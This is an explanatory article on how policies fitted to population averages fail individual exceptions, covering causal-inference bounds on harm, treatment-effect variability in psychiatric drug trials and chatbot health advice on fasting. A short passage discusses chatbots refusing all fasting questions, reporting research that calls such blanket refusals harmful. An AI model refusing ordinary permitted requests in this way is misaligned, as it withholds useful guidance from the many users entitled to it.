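# Individual differences as a limit on policies learned from populations

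## What it means to be an exception to a learned rule

Many decisions about individuals now follow population-level policies, which are rules for choosing actions, fitted to data from many people so that they do well on average. Examples include a bank's credit score and a treatment guideline based on trials with thousands of patients. A policy's default is the action it prescribes without special information about the person concerned. An exception is a person for whom another available action is better than the default. Advice on diet and exercise is a reasonable default for many health questions, but *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), an audit of real conversations, lists as unsafe an answer that gave this advice to a user with severe anemia, who needed urgent medical care.

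A chatbot also fits the description, though less obviously, since it writes a fresh reply each time. Many people send it the same message, and where it cannot tell them apart, one way of answering has to serve them all. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company's account of how its chatbot Claude should behave, calls Claude's decisions about how to respond "more like policies than individual choices". It recommends imagining 1,000 users sending the same message and looking for the best reply to all of them. In one example, they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas. Most are probably curious or careful, so the reply should tell them what not to combine and why, even if a few mean harm.

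The same document describes default behaviors as the best ones in a given context "absent other information". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. Under either definition, learning more about the user can change the right answer.

### Why a good average leaves some people badly served

The usual way to fit a rule is to pick a measure of error, called the loss, and search for the rule with the smallest average loss over the people in the data. For a rule *f*, a loss ℓ and *n* people, where person *i* has features *xᵢ* and outcome *yᵢ*, this average is (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*). Each person's loss has the same weight, 1/*n*.

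Suppose a clinic stocks a drug in 10- and 20-milligram tablets and has to give all its patients the same one. Of its 100 patients, 90 need 10 milligrams and 10 need 20. If the loss is 1 for a wrong dose and 0 for a right one, the 10-milligram rule has an average loss of 0.1 and the 20-milligram rule has an average loss of 0.9. The clinic picks the 10-milligram rule, which is correct by this measure, but the same ten patients then get half the dose they need every time. The average loss would be 0.1 whether those ten recovered a little late or died, unless the loss was designed to account for that difference.

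Real fitting procedures favor the majority in the same way. In a simulation in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), the ordinary fit, working as intended to minimize average loss, had the best average loss of the methods compared and the worst loss for the minority group. An estimator designed around the worst-off group did the reverse. Some methods in between achieved much of the improvement for the minority with a smaller increase in average loss.

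Testing the rule may not reveal the problem either, because the usual test scores are also averages. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) find averages throughout the process of building such rules, both in the training objectives (maximum likelihood, empirical risk minimization) and in the performance metrics (accuracy, precision, recall). They argue that a decision-maker should not simply presume that a rule fits the person at hand.

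People also generalize from averages, but Cen and Raghavan worry that software will repeat the same mistake across many decisions. If one employer undervalues a good résumé, the next may still like it. But when many employers run the same screening program, an applicant whom the program underrates can lose one job after another for the same reason.

A person who is an exception to a learned rule can't always point to a mistake. When a judge follows a risk score and denies bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come to court, so even if the score was wrong for that defendant, no record will show the error.

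### Five ways of being atypical

An atypical user is one who differs from most of the population in some respect. That can mean at least five things.

- The person has rare features, like someone with blood type AB negative who asks how to lower their blood pressure.
- A model predicts the person badly: speech recognition works poorly for people with minority accents, a failure noted in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024).
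- The person responds differently to the same action, as when penicillin, which helps most patients with a certain infection, sets off a violent allergic reaction in one of them.
- The same error does this person more harm: a navigation app that underestimates a drive by twenty minutes makes one driver late for coffee and another miss a flight.
- The person wants something different, like the user in Anthropic's document who would rather vent about personal troubles without a suggestion of therapy.

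A person can be an exception in one of these senses without being one in the others. The patient with the rare blood type may be easy to predict and want what everybody wants. The allergic patient can have an ordinary medical file. The app gave both drivers the same wrong estimate, so it predicted them equally badly, and the one at the airport may have been the more typical motorist. Someone who wants to vent can be average in age, health and everything else. A model can also make bad predictions about a person with no unusual traits because the outcome is close to random.

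A person who is atypical in one of these ways is an exception only if some other available action would serve them better. The difference between one person's outcomes under two actions is called their individual treatment effect. Blood type has no bearing on the usual advice about blood pressure, so the AB-negative patient should get the usual advice. If a model's estimate of how long a patient will live is wrong by several years, but every patient with the disease should have the same treatment, the error doesn't change the choice of treatment. The allergic patient is an exception if another antibiotic works. If penicillin were the only drug that could save them, doctors might give it under close supervision, and the patient would be unlucky but not an exception. The driver with the flight is an exception if the app could have advised leaving earlier, and the user who wants to vent is one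 if listening is the better response.

Cen and Raghavan use "exception" more loosely, in places including cases just because a model performs badly on them. The narrower sense is more useful for deciding what a system should do, because it requires that a better action exist.

### Where exceptions come from

Cen and Raghavan give four causes of exceptions, only one of which is that some kinds of people are scarce in the data. They remark that if scarcity were the only cause, exceptions would be fairly predictable and easy to handle.

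Sampling bias leaves some types of person with too few cases in the data. For example, a medical condition might occur only once in a dataset drawn from the general population. Getting that single case wrong adds very little to the average loss, so the fitted rule may do badly for every later patient who has the condition. More data on such patients would help.

More data does not help when a model lacks the capacity to express a pattern. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship will be about right over part of the range and wrong over the rest, however many points one adds. The clinic's rule of one tablet for all is an extreme case. A larger model may help, but *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) describes earlier experiments which found that enlarging a model past the point where it makes no errors on its training data can increase its errors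 on minority groups. The larger model learns spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that do not reflect a real connection. In the setting the paper itself analyzes, discarding part of the majority's data improves performance for the minority.

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the people a rule was learned from and the people it is applied to. Cen and Raghavan imagine an algorithm trained on American criminal justice data and then used in the United Kingdom. British defendants look like exceptions relative to the training data, even though they may be ordinary in their own country.

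Their last cause of exceptions is partial observability, which means the rule lacks some of the relevant information. A computer science department that admits graduate students based only on their undergraduate major and grades may turn away a qualified applicant who majored in something else and then spent years in relevant work, because the rule does not use work experience as an input.

Exceptions are hidden when the way a person differs does not show in anything the system observes. A rule that takes only major and grades must give the same answer to two applicants who share both. A larger sample, a more flexible model, or a perfect match between the training data and the later applicants would not change that. If a blood test could identify the clinic's ten patients, the clinic could order it and stop treating everyone alike. Without a test, the clinic can know that about one patient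 in ten is getting the wrong tablet but not which patients they are.

Chatbots often have this limitation. OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer.

### Three people ask about fasting

Suppose three adults who want to lose weight ask a chatbot, in the same words, whether they should try intermittent fasting, which means eating only within certain hours of the day or eating very little on certain days.

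The first person has no relevant illness. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, analyzed 22 randomized trials and concluded that fasting may make little to no difference to weight loss compared with regular dietary advice in adults with overweight or obesity. The evidence on adverse events is very uncertain. A sensible default is therefore to treat fasting as one of several options, probably no better than an ordinary diet, and a person who finds it easier to keep to can try a moderate version.

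The second user has type 2 diabetes, takes insulin, and says so. Insulin lowers blood sugar whether or not the person has eaten, so fasting can cause hypoglycemia, a dangerous drop in blood sugar. Lucchin, Cimmino and colleagues (2026), in *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction*, a review of the clinical literature, conclude that fasting is feasible for such patients if they monitor their glucose and have their medication adjusted, but that they should not try it on their own. This user therefore needs different advice, though not necessarily a refusal. The better answer would be to see a clinician before the first fast to go over insulin doses, blood sugar checks and when to stop fasting.

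According to the systematic review *Effects of intermittent fasting on HbA1c and weight*, patients on oral diabetes drugs reported adverse events more often than patients on insulin. This may be because clinicians adjusted the insulin patients' doses and watched them more closely, though there were few insulin-only studies. If so, the insulin patients reported adverse events less often because their doctors treated them as exceptions.

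The third person has an eating disorder and does not mention it. Lucchin and colleagues advise that people with eating disorders should generally avoid fasting. Restriction is a core part of anorexia, and people with bulimia may fast to make up for a binge. Treatment aims for regular, adequate and flexible eating, which a fasting schedule works against. So the default is bad advice for this person, and a much better answer exists. But the chatbot receives only the question, and a healthy user could have typed the same one.

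The person on insulin is a visible exception only because they mentioned the insulin. The person with the eating disorder didn't mention the disorder, so the exception is hidden. In principle they could reveal it in one sentence, but they may never write it. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, note that people with eating disorders often under-report their symptoms and do not see their behavior as a problem, and that some may give a chatbot misleading information to stay anonymous.

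Fasting is so common that interest in it reveals little about a person by itself. The clinical article *Intermittent fasting* cites a Canadian survey of 2,762 adolescents and young adults in which 47.7 percent of female and 38.4 percent of male participants had fasted during the previous year. Those who fasted were also more likely to show signs of disordered eating. The review *Sex-Specific Responses to Intermittent Fasting* explains that researchers do not know whether fasting contributes to eating disorders, whether people already at risk are more likely to take it up, or both. Either way, if the association holds among a chatbot's users, those who ask about fasting include a higher proportion of hidden exceptions than the general public.

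*Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a disclosure can change a model's answers. Three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answered 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum, both with and without a short biography of the user. High-risk answers were about twice as common without the biography. A biography that mentioned an eating disorder raised the average safety score by 10 to 14 points out of 100. An AI model graded the answers, and when it disagreed with a clinician who checked a sample, it was more often too lenient than too strict, so the scores may overstate how safe the answers were.

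These users were not strictly hidden, however. Forum members use jargon such as "UGW" for ultimate goal weight, and the models often failed to act on such cues in the question. Neutral requests are closer to the third user's case. Pucci and colleagues had a clinician judge a sample of answers from three small open models of 2024, and up to about 30 percent of the answers to neutral requests counted as unsafe. Larger and newer models may do better, but they will still lack any fact that the user has left out.

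A chatbot could protect the third user by refusing to discuss fasting with anyone. Wang and colleagues argue against such blanket refusals, which treat ordinary concerns about food as signs of illness and withhold useful guidance from everyone else. Giving everyone the default advice could seriously harm the third user. Asking every user about their medical history first would catch some exceptions, but it would be intrusive and would miss people who do not think of themselves as ill. This leaves the question of when a system should treat a user as an exception.

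## Average effects, individual effects and the share of people made worse off

To recognize an exception, a system would have to compare what would happen to the same person under the default and under the alternative. But the data behind a population-level policy come from other people, each of whom usually received only one of the two actions. Such data contain much more information about averages than about any one person.

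### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe this comparison in terms of potential outcomes. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) traces this framework to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomized experiments in the 1920s. For example, a doctor can give a patient a drug (action 1) or withhold it (action 0). The patient has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) with the drug and *Y*(0) without it, but only one of them happens. If the outcome of interest is recovery, each equals 1 if the patient recovers under that action and 0 otherwise.

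Four quantities follow from this pair.

- The individual treatment effect (ITE) is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) for one person. It is +1 for a patient who recovers only with the drug, −1 for a patient who recovers only without it, and 0 for a patient whose outcome is the same either way.
- The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of the ITE over the whole population, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)].
- The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the same mean among people who share the observed features *x*, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*].
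- The fraction negatively affected is the share of people with a negative ITE, P(*Y*(1) < *Y*(0)).

If giving the drug is the default, the fraction negatively affected is the share of patients who are exceptions to it.

The share of people made worse off can be large even when the average effect is zero. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, describes a website test in which half of the users shown the old version click, as do half of those shown the new one. The click counts would be the same if the change affected nobody or if everyone who would have clicked on the old version ignored the new one and everyone else did the opposite.

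### What an unlimited experiment leaves open

An experiment can measure the ATE because the average of a difference equals the difference of two averages: E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] = E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)]. The first average comes from people who get the drug and the second from people who don't. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from the drug and chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow. An experiment can measure the CATE the same way among people who share the observed features, though with fewer people to average over.

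The individual treatment effect (ITE) cannot be observed directly, because nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, the drug may have saved them, or they may have been about to recover anyway. If they take it and die, the drug may have killed them or failed to save them. As Dawid and Senn (2023) point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the ITE remains unknown even after the outcome is observed.

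Holland accepts that people can sometimes work out an individual effect. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the room light up can reasonably conclude that the switch caused it, provided the lamp wasn't already flickering by itself. But a child who has spent a year in a new arithmetic program can't go back and spend the same year in the standard one. Advice is usually more like the arithmetic program, because a user who has acted on a chatbot's answer can't return to the moment before reading it and try another.

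The fraction negatively affected is harder to estimate than the ATE, although both describe a whole population, because it depends on which two outcomes belong to the same person. A trial shows how outcomes are distributed under each treatment but, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Harm*, not how they pair up within individuals.

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, describe a trial in which 10 percent of patients die with the drug and 10 percent die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10 percent of patients and kill another 10 percent. Even a trial with a billion patients would produce the same death rates in both cases. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. A randomized trial identifies the average treatment effect, but not individual treatment effects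 or, except in special cases, the share of people made worse off.

### From the average to one patient

Mueller and Pearl also imagine a trial of a drug for a deadly disease in which 49 percent of patients recover with the drug and 21 percent recover without it. The ATE is +28 percentage points. Suppose a doctor reads this result and concludes that the drug will be good for the next patient. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

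1. More patients recovered with the drug than without it.
2. The drug caused the difference.
3. This patient comes from the kind of population that the trial studied.
4. Recovery, as the trial measured it, is what matters to this patient.
5. The drug affects this patient in the same direction as it affects patients on average.

More of the treated patients in the trial recovered, and random assignment justifies the claim that the drug was the cause. But this patient may not belong to the population studied. Cinelli and colleagues cite thalidomide, which was prescribed as a sleep aid and caused birth defects when pregnant women took it. Kallus adds that the measured outcome may not be the one people care about. A patient might survive with side effects that the trial never recorded. A careful doctor can at least look into both questions.

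The argument fails because nobody can directly check its premise that the drug affects this patient in the same direction as the average. The premise would be true if all patients responded alike, but Holland classes such homogeneity assumptions as untestable. Testing this one would require seeing the same people's outcomes both with and without the drug. The premise also doesn't follow from the other four, since a positive average is compatible with many negative individual effects.

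A weaker conclusion survives. If the doctor knows nothing else about the patient, the drug raises the chance of recovery from 21 to 49 percent. That is a good reason to make the drug the default, and the doctor would be right to recommend it. It does not follow that the patient will be better off for having taken it. (Statisticians disagree about whether a harm that nobody can observe should affect the decision at all.)

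### Bounds on the share who end up worse off

The trial cannot determine how many patients the drug harms, but it does limit the number. There are four types of patient: those who recover either way, those who recover only with the drug, those who recover only without it, and those who don't recover either way. The drug helps the second type and harms the third. Out of every 100 patients, 49 recover with the drug, which is the number who recover either way plus the number it helps. Without the drug, 21 recover, which is the number who recover either way plus the number it harms. The difference is 28, so the drug helps 28 more people than it harms, whatever the mix of types.

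The number of patients harmed could be zero, if all 21 who recover without the drug would also recover with it. It cannot exceed 21, because a harmed patient is by definition one who would have recovered without the drug. The table shows the two extremes.

| Type of patient | With the drug | Without the drug | ITE | Per 100, least harm | Per 100, most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | recovers | recovers | 0 | 21 | 0 |
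| Helped by the drug | recovers | dies | +1 | 28 | 49 |
| Harmed by the drug | dies | recovers | −1 | 0 | 21 |
| Dies either way | dies | dies | 0 | 51 | 30 |

Both mixes produce recovery rates of 49 and 21 percent, and so does every mix in between. The share of patients harmed could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 21 percent, and enrolling more patients would not narrow that range.

Kallus proves a general version for outcomes with two possible values. Let μ₁(*x*) be the recovery rate with the drug among people with features *x*, and μ₀(*x*) their recovery rate without it. Then

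E[max(μ₀(*X*) − μ₁(*X*), 0)] ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ E[min(μ₀(*X*), 1 − μ₁(*X*))],

where E is the average over all the features that occur in the population.

The formula comes from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, an old result about overlapping events. If one event has probability *p* and another has probability *q*, the chance that both happen is at most the smaller of the two. It is at least *p* + *q* − 1, because the two events together cannot cover more than the whole population. The drug harms a patient who would recover without it, which has probability μ₀, but would not recover with it, which has probability 1 − μ₁. The probability of harm is therefore at most the smaller of μ₀ and 1 − μ₁, and at least μ₀ + (1 − μ₁) − 1 = μ₀ − μ₁, or zero if that is negative. Kallus applies these bounds within each group of people who share features, then averages over the groups.

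The bounds are sharp, meaning that for any value between them, a population with exactly that share of harmed people could have produced the observed data. The same data therefore can't justify a narrower range without added assumptions.

Kallus also proves that the range narrows to a single number only if, in practically every group with the same features, all members have the same outcome under at least one of the two actions. For example, if everyone in a group would recover without the drug, then the drug harmed every treated member who dies. Real patients with the same features rarely all have the same outcome under either action.

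### When a feature divides the patients

Suppose a blood test divides the patients in this trial into two groups, with 90 percent in group A and 10 percent in group B.

| Group | Share of patients | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it | CATE (points) | Share the drug harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 53% | 18% | +35 | 0–18% |
| B | 10% | 13% | 48% | −35 | 35–48% |
| Everyone | 100% | 49% | 21% | +28 (the ATE) | 3.5–21% |

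The overall recovery rates are still 49 percent with the drug (0.9 × 53 + 0.1 × 13) and 21 percent without it (0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 48). But in group B, recovery falls from 48 percent without the drug to 13 percent with it. Whatever the mix of the four types, the drug must harm at least 35 of every 100 people in the group to produce that fall. Group B is a tenth of the population, so the drug harms at least 3.5 percent of all patients. Before the test, group A's gains hid this harm in the overall rates. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, averaging over everyone first lets positive and negative differences cancel, so computing bounds group by group makes them at least as tight and often tighter.

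The upper bound is still 21 percent. In both groups, the share who recover without the drug is smaller than the share who die with it, so the recovery rate without the drug is the upper bound for each group, and those rates average to 21 percent. To lower the overall bound, a test would have to identify a group in which the share who die with the drug is smaller than the share who recover without it. For example, if 60 percent of a group recover without the drug and 95 percent recover with it, the drug can harm at most 5 percent of that group.

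The best rule based on the blood test alone is to treat group A and not group B. This raises recovery to 0.9 × 53 + 0.1 × 48 = 52.5 percent, from 49 percent when everyone gets the drug.

Even so, some patients may be getting the wrong action. Up to 18 percent of group A might have recovered only without the drug, and up to 13 percent of group B might have recovered only with it, for a total of up to 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 13 = 17.5 percent of all patients. Kallus also gives a general formula for this case. When every group receives the action that is better for it on average, the share of people who would have done better with the other action lies between 0 and E[min(μ₀, 1 − μ₀, μ₁, 1 − μ₁)]. The lower limit is always zero, so no one can prove from data of this kind that the best available policy gives anyone the worse action.

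The width of that range matters to anyone deciding whether to look for more exceptions. Recovery would reach 70 percent if the full 17.5 percent exist and doctors could find them all, but if none exist, no use of this drug could raise recovery above 52.5 percent. The trial and the blood test are consistent with either possibility.

The effects in groups A and B are CATEs, and a CATE is "still an average treatment effect" (Schuessler, Sverdrup and Tibshirani, 2025, *Statistical Learning for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*). Up to 13 in 100 patients in group B need the drug, so a patient in that group is not necessarily an exception to the default of giving it. A patient in group A may be an exception that the test fails to reveal. The blood test result therefore changes the best guess about a patient but doesn't establish what the drug would do to them.

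More features would help if they were the right ones. Schuessler and colleagues give the example of HER2, a protein that marks about a fifth of breast cancers. It makes these tumors more resistant to chemotherapy and more sensitive to drugs that target the protein. But ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups. A trial with 2,000 patients would have roughly one treated and one untreated patient in each, far too few to estimate an effect. Researchers get around this with models that pool information across similar groups, but the estimates then depend on how well the model fits.

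Kallus applied the bounds to data from an experiment in France that gave unemployed people standard assistance, counseling from a public provider or counseling from a private one, and measured whether they found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counseling had a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might well make the change, especially if it saved money. When calculated without personal features, the lower bound on the share harmed was zero. When Kallus included features recorded before the experiment, both the bound and its confidence interval rose above zero. The change must therefore leave some people without work who would have found it within six months under the private program.

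The features were not very informative, and the analysis cannot identify which people are made worse off. Kallus suggests looking first at those whose CATE is zero or negative. In the blood-test example, those are the people in group B. That would be a sensible place to start, but up to 18 percent of group A might also be worse off with the drug.

### Evidence from people's own choices

Mueller and Pearl argue that researchers can narrow the range further by also recording what people do when they are free to choose. In their example, the trial gives survival rates of 49 percent with the drug and 21 percent without it, for both men and women. Outside the trial, 70 percent of men take the drug, and the survival rate is 70 percent both among men who take it and among men who avoid it.

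Men who take the drug and survive therefore make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of all men. According to the trial, 49 percent is also the share of all men who would survive if every man took it, so none of the men who avoid the drug would have survived if they had taken it. Yet 70 percent of the men who avoid it, or 21 percent of all men, survive. The drug would have killed them, so the share of men harmed is 21 percent. Women choose the drug at the same rate as men, but 27 percent survive with it and 70 percent without it, and similar arithmetic puts the share of women harmed at zero. The trial alone showed no sign of a difference between the sexes.

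Mueller and Pearl chose these numbers so that the range would narrow to a single value. Their calculation also assumes that the drug works the same way in a trial as it does for people who choose it themselves, an assumption they acknowledge clinical experts rarely rely on. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, combine the same trial with less convenient survey figures, also invented, and the range for harm narrows only from 0–21 percent to 0–16 percent. Adding the assumption that the drug lowers nobody's chance of recovery reduces the upper limit to 11.5 percent. The stronger assumption that it never turns a recovery into a death reduces the limit to zero, but this assumes the answer to the original question.

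A drug that lowers nobody's chances of recovery could still harm up to 11.5 percent of patients, because outcomes may be partly luck even after everything relevant about a person is fixed. Suppose all patients are identical, each with a 49 percent chance of recovery with the drug and a 21 percent chance without it, and the two potential outcomes are independent. Then about 11 percent of patients (0.21 × 0.51) would die with the drug but would have recovered without it. Watson and Beckers count these cases as harm, although the drug more than doubled everyone's chances.

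No test could have identified these patients as exceptions in advance, and the best possible advice would still have been to take the drug. The same may be true of some of the 17.5 percent in the blood-test example. An upper bound on harm is therefore a poor estimate of how many people a better-informed system could help.

### Estimating gains and losses separately

The fraction negatively affected measures what share of people are made worse off but not by how much, which Sawant and Stensrud consider a drawback. A patient who takes a day longer to recover counts the same as one who dies. Two recent papers divide effects into finer categories.

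Yan and colleagues separate a treatment's direct effects from its indirect ones. A cancer drug, for example, may attack the tumor directly and harm the patient indirectly through its toxicity. In one of their constructed examples, the direct effect hurts half of the population and the indirect effect makes up for it, while for the other half the indirect effect hurts and the direct effect makes up for it. Nobody is worse off overall, so the fraction negatively affected is zero, yet the treatment harms everyone through one route or the other. Knowing the route could be useful, since doctors may be able to reduce a drug's toxicity without giving up the drug. An experiment still yields only bounds on the share of people harmed through each route.

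Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Average Effects*, divide the CATE into gains and losses for outcomes measured on a scale, such as money or blood pressure. They count each person's ITE toward the gains if it is positive and toward the losses if it is negative:

CATE(*x*) = E[max(ITE, 0) | *X* = *x*] − E[max(−ITE, 0) | *X* = *x*].

A CATE of 2 could be a gain of 3 minus a loss of 1, or a gain of 50 minus a loss of 48. When the outcome can only be 0 or 1, the two parts are the share of people helped and the share harmed. Data on one outcome per person cannot determine the parts exactly unless we assume, roughly, that people with the highest outcomes under one action also have the highest under the other. Kawakami and Tian derive bounds on the two parts that do not require this assumption.

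They apply the method to insurance records to estimate how body mass index (BMI) affects the annual medical bills of 30-year-old non-smoking men with one child. Going from a BMI of 20 to 40 adds an estimated $3,955 to the bill on average, the net of $4,068 in increases and $112 in decreases. Even without the assumption about ranks, the decreases come to at most $1,063, so the average fairly represents the direction of the effect. However, the data are observational and cover few people, and the confidence interval for the average is wide and includes zero.

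The effects are less clear when everyone's BMI rises by 3 points. The average increase is only $357, made up of $508 in increases and $151 in decreases if people keep their rank. Without that assumption, the increases could be as high as $2,445 and the decreases as high as $2,087. Kawakami and Tian suggest that unmeasured factors, such as income or other illnesses, may explain why the effect differs among men who look the same in the records.

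## How much people differ in their response to the same treatment

Psychiatrists often see one patient recover within weeks on a drug that seems to do nothing for the next. The drug could still have helped both by the same small amount, since a psychiatrist can't tell from either patient's outcome how much the drug contributed. The difference in outcomes therefore doesn't show that the drug affects the two very differently, or that its average effect is a poor guide to either.

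Trial reports encourage the same mistake when they call a patient a "responder" because their depression score fell by half or more, since scores also fall on placebo. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, simulated a trial with 30 patients. In one version, the patients who did best on the drug would also have done best on placebo, so the "responders" gained the least from treatment.

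### Comparing the spread of outcomes

A trial can still provide indirect evidence of how much individual effects vary. If a drug improves every patient's outcome by two points, the spread of outcomes doesn't change. If it improves some patients' outcomes by ten points and worsens others' by six, the spread will usually increase. Researchers therefore calculate the variability ratio (VR) by dividing the standard deviation of outcomes in the drug group, a measure of their spread, by the standard deviation in the placebo group.

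A ratio that clearly differs from 1 is evidence that the effect varies between people. Boileau, Zaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* that this test works even when nobody recorded the feature responsible for the difference. Comparing spreads can therefore detect differences that a CATE would miss, but it can't identify who responds differently.

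A ratio of 1 is much harder to interpret. Suppose half of a group would improve by 4 points on placebo and the other half by 12. A drug that adds 2 points for everyone produces improvements of 6 and 14. A second drug that adds 10 points for the first half and subtracts 6 for the other half produces improvements of 14 and 6. The two drugs have the same average effect and produce the same set of outcomes, so the ratio is 1 for both, even though the second drug harms half the patients.

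The second drug hides its harm by helping exactly the patients who would do badly on placebo. If it gave out the same gains and losses at random, the spread would more than double. What matters is therefore the correlation ρ between a patient's outcome on placebo and the drug's effect on that patient. Write σ₀ for the standard deviation of outcomes on placebo and σ for the standard deviation of the individual effects. Since a patient's outcome on the drug is their placebo outcome plus their individual effect,

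VR² = 1 + (σ/σ₀)² + 2ρ(σ/σ₀).

When VR is exactly 1, this equation has two solutions: σ = 0, meaning the drug has the same effect on everyone, and σ = −2ρσ₀. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so the second solution requires a negative ρ. A ratio of 1 therefore rules out varying effects if ρ is zero or positive, but not if it is negative.

### Antidepressants

Antidepressants beat placebo by an average of about 2 points on the Hamilton scale, a depression rating that runs from 0 to 52. Many clinicians doubt that patients would notice such a small difference. Defenders of the drugs often argue that the average mixes people who benefit a lot with people who don't benefit at all.

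Munkholm and colleagues looked for signs of such a mixture in 222 placebo-controlled trials with 61,144 adults. The ratio was 0.98 for patients' final scores and 1.00 for the change in their scores, with narrow margins of error. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) analyzed 169 trials with 58,687 patients and also found a ratio very close to 1, with a plausible range of 0.98 to 1.02. Both teams used the same public collection of trials, so their agreement mainly confirms the calculation.

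An earlier analysis of these data concluded that the drug's effect does vary between people. It divided each standard deviation by the average improvement, which makes sense if the spread of outcomes grows in proportion to the average. Volkmann and colleagues found that the spread barely grows with the average, so the adjustment had made outcomes on the drug look less variable than they were.

They then calculated how much variation a ratio of 1.02, the top of their range, would allow. The table shows some of their results, which assume individual effects follow a bell curve around the average of 2 points. The last column, the share of patients made worse off, follows from the same assumptions.

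| Correlation ρ | Largest standard deviation of the effect (points) | Patients who gain more than 7 points | Patients worse off than on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 12.4 | 34% | 44% |
| −0.4 | 6.5 | 22% | 38% |
| −0.2 | 3.7 | 9% | 29% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 9% |
| +0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |

The same trials are thus consistent with a drug that harms almost nobody and with one that harms more than a third of its users. Volkmann and colleagues think a strong negative correlation is unlikely and a nearly constant effect is the simplest explanation. Munkholm and colleagues also think it is most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies to the individual patient.

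That is a sensible working assumption for a doctor with no other information. But the average gain is only 2 points and the ratio is near 1, so a large group of patients can benefit greatly only if another group does worse than it would on placebo. Anyone who defends antidepressants by arguing that they work very well for some people should expect to find both groups.

### A finding reversed by one assumption

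Antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia also seemed at first to affect patients similarly. A meta-analysis by McCutcheon and colleagues found that outcomes varied, if anything, less on the drugs than on placebo, and concluded that the effect was probably fairly constant. *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia* (McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues, 2022), the team's later reanalysis of the same 66 trials and 17,202 patients, concluded instead that the drugs' effects vary widely.

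The first analysis had implicitly assumed that ρ was not negative. But a patient who would improve greatly on placebo has few symptoms left for a drug to remove, so a negative correlation is plausible. The team estimated it in three ways:

- In one trial, patients on placebo later switched to the drug. The more they had improved on placebo, the less they improved after the switch (ρ = −0.62).
- A regression in the same trial predicted each patient's benefit from age, gender and severity at the start (ρ = −0.32).
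- Across the 66 trials, those with larger improvements on placebo found smaller drug effects (ρ = −0.39).

The team used the weakest of these, −0.32. The average benefit was 8.6 points on a standard symptom scale, and the estimated standard deviation of the individual effects was 13.5 points. If effects follow a bell curve, a quarter of patients gain at least 17.7 points and another quarter do at least half a point worse than they would have on placebo.

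Nearly all of this variation comes from the assumed correlation. When the ratio is near 1, assuming a correlation of −0.32 makes the standard deviation of the effects in the equation's second solution about 0.64 times that of the placebo outcomes, whatever else the trials contain. The headline figure of 17,202 patients is therefore a little misleading, because the conclusion depends on a correlation from a single trial in which 88 people received placebo.

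At least two of the methods McCutcheon and colleagues used are biased toward a negative correlation, though they see no reason for such a bias. In the first method, the score at the end of the placebo period is also the starting score for the drug period, so a patient who happens to have a good day at that visit will seem to improve a lot on placebo and little on the drug. The comparison across trials has a similar flaw, because a trial whose placebo group does well by luck will report a smaller drug effect. Volkmann and colleagues had also warned that a correlation across trials may differ from the one across individuals, even in sign. The regression is less prone to these problems but captures only differences related to age, gender and severity.

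The reanalysis shows that the earlier conclusion was too strong, and the same objection applies to antidepressants. But the reanalysis doesn't establish that antipsychotics leave a quarter of patients worse off. Boileau and colleagues expect that differences in effect will rarely cancel exactly enough to make the spreads equal. Settling the question would require trials that repeatedly switch the same patients between drug and placebo.

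Even specialists can mistake variation in outcomes for variation in treatment effects. In *Understanding variability*, a guide to the method, Howes and Chapman (2024) compare two imaginary antidepressants that both beat placebo by 2 points on average. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 4 points in the first drug's trial and 10 in the second's. From these figures, Howes and Chapman calculate that about 7 percent of patients on the first drug and 27 percent on the second gain at least 8 points over placebo. But this calculation assumes that the drugs caused all the variation in outcomes. If outcomes varied just as much in the placebo groups, both drugs might give every patient the same 2-point benefit.

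### Clopidogrel, where the cause is known

The evidence is much better for clopidogrel, a drug that doctors prescribe after heart attacks and strokes to prevent blood clots. It is inactive until liver enzymes convert it into its working form. One of the most important of these enzymes is made by the gene *CYP2C19*, and some versions of this gene produce an enzyme that doesn't work. Everyone has two copies of the gene. People with two nonworking copies are called poor metabolizers, and people with one are usually intermediate metabolizers.

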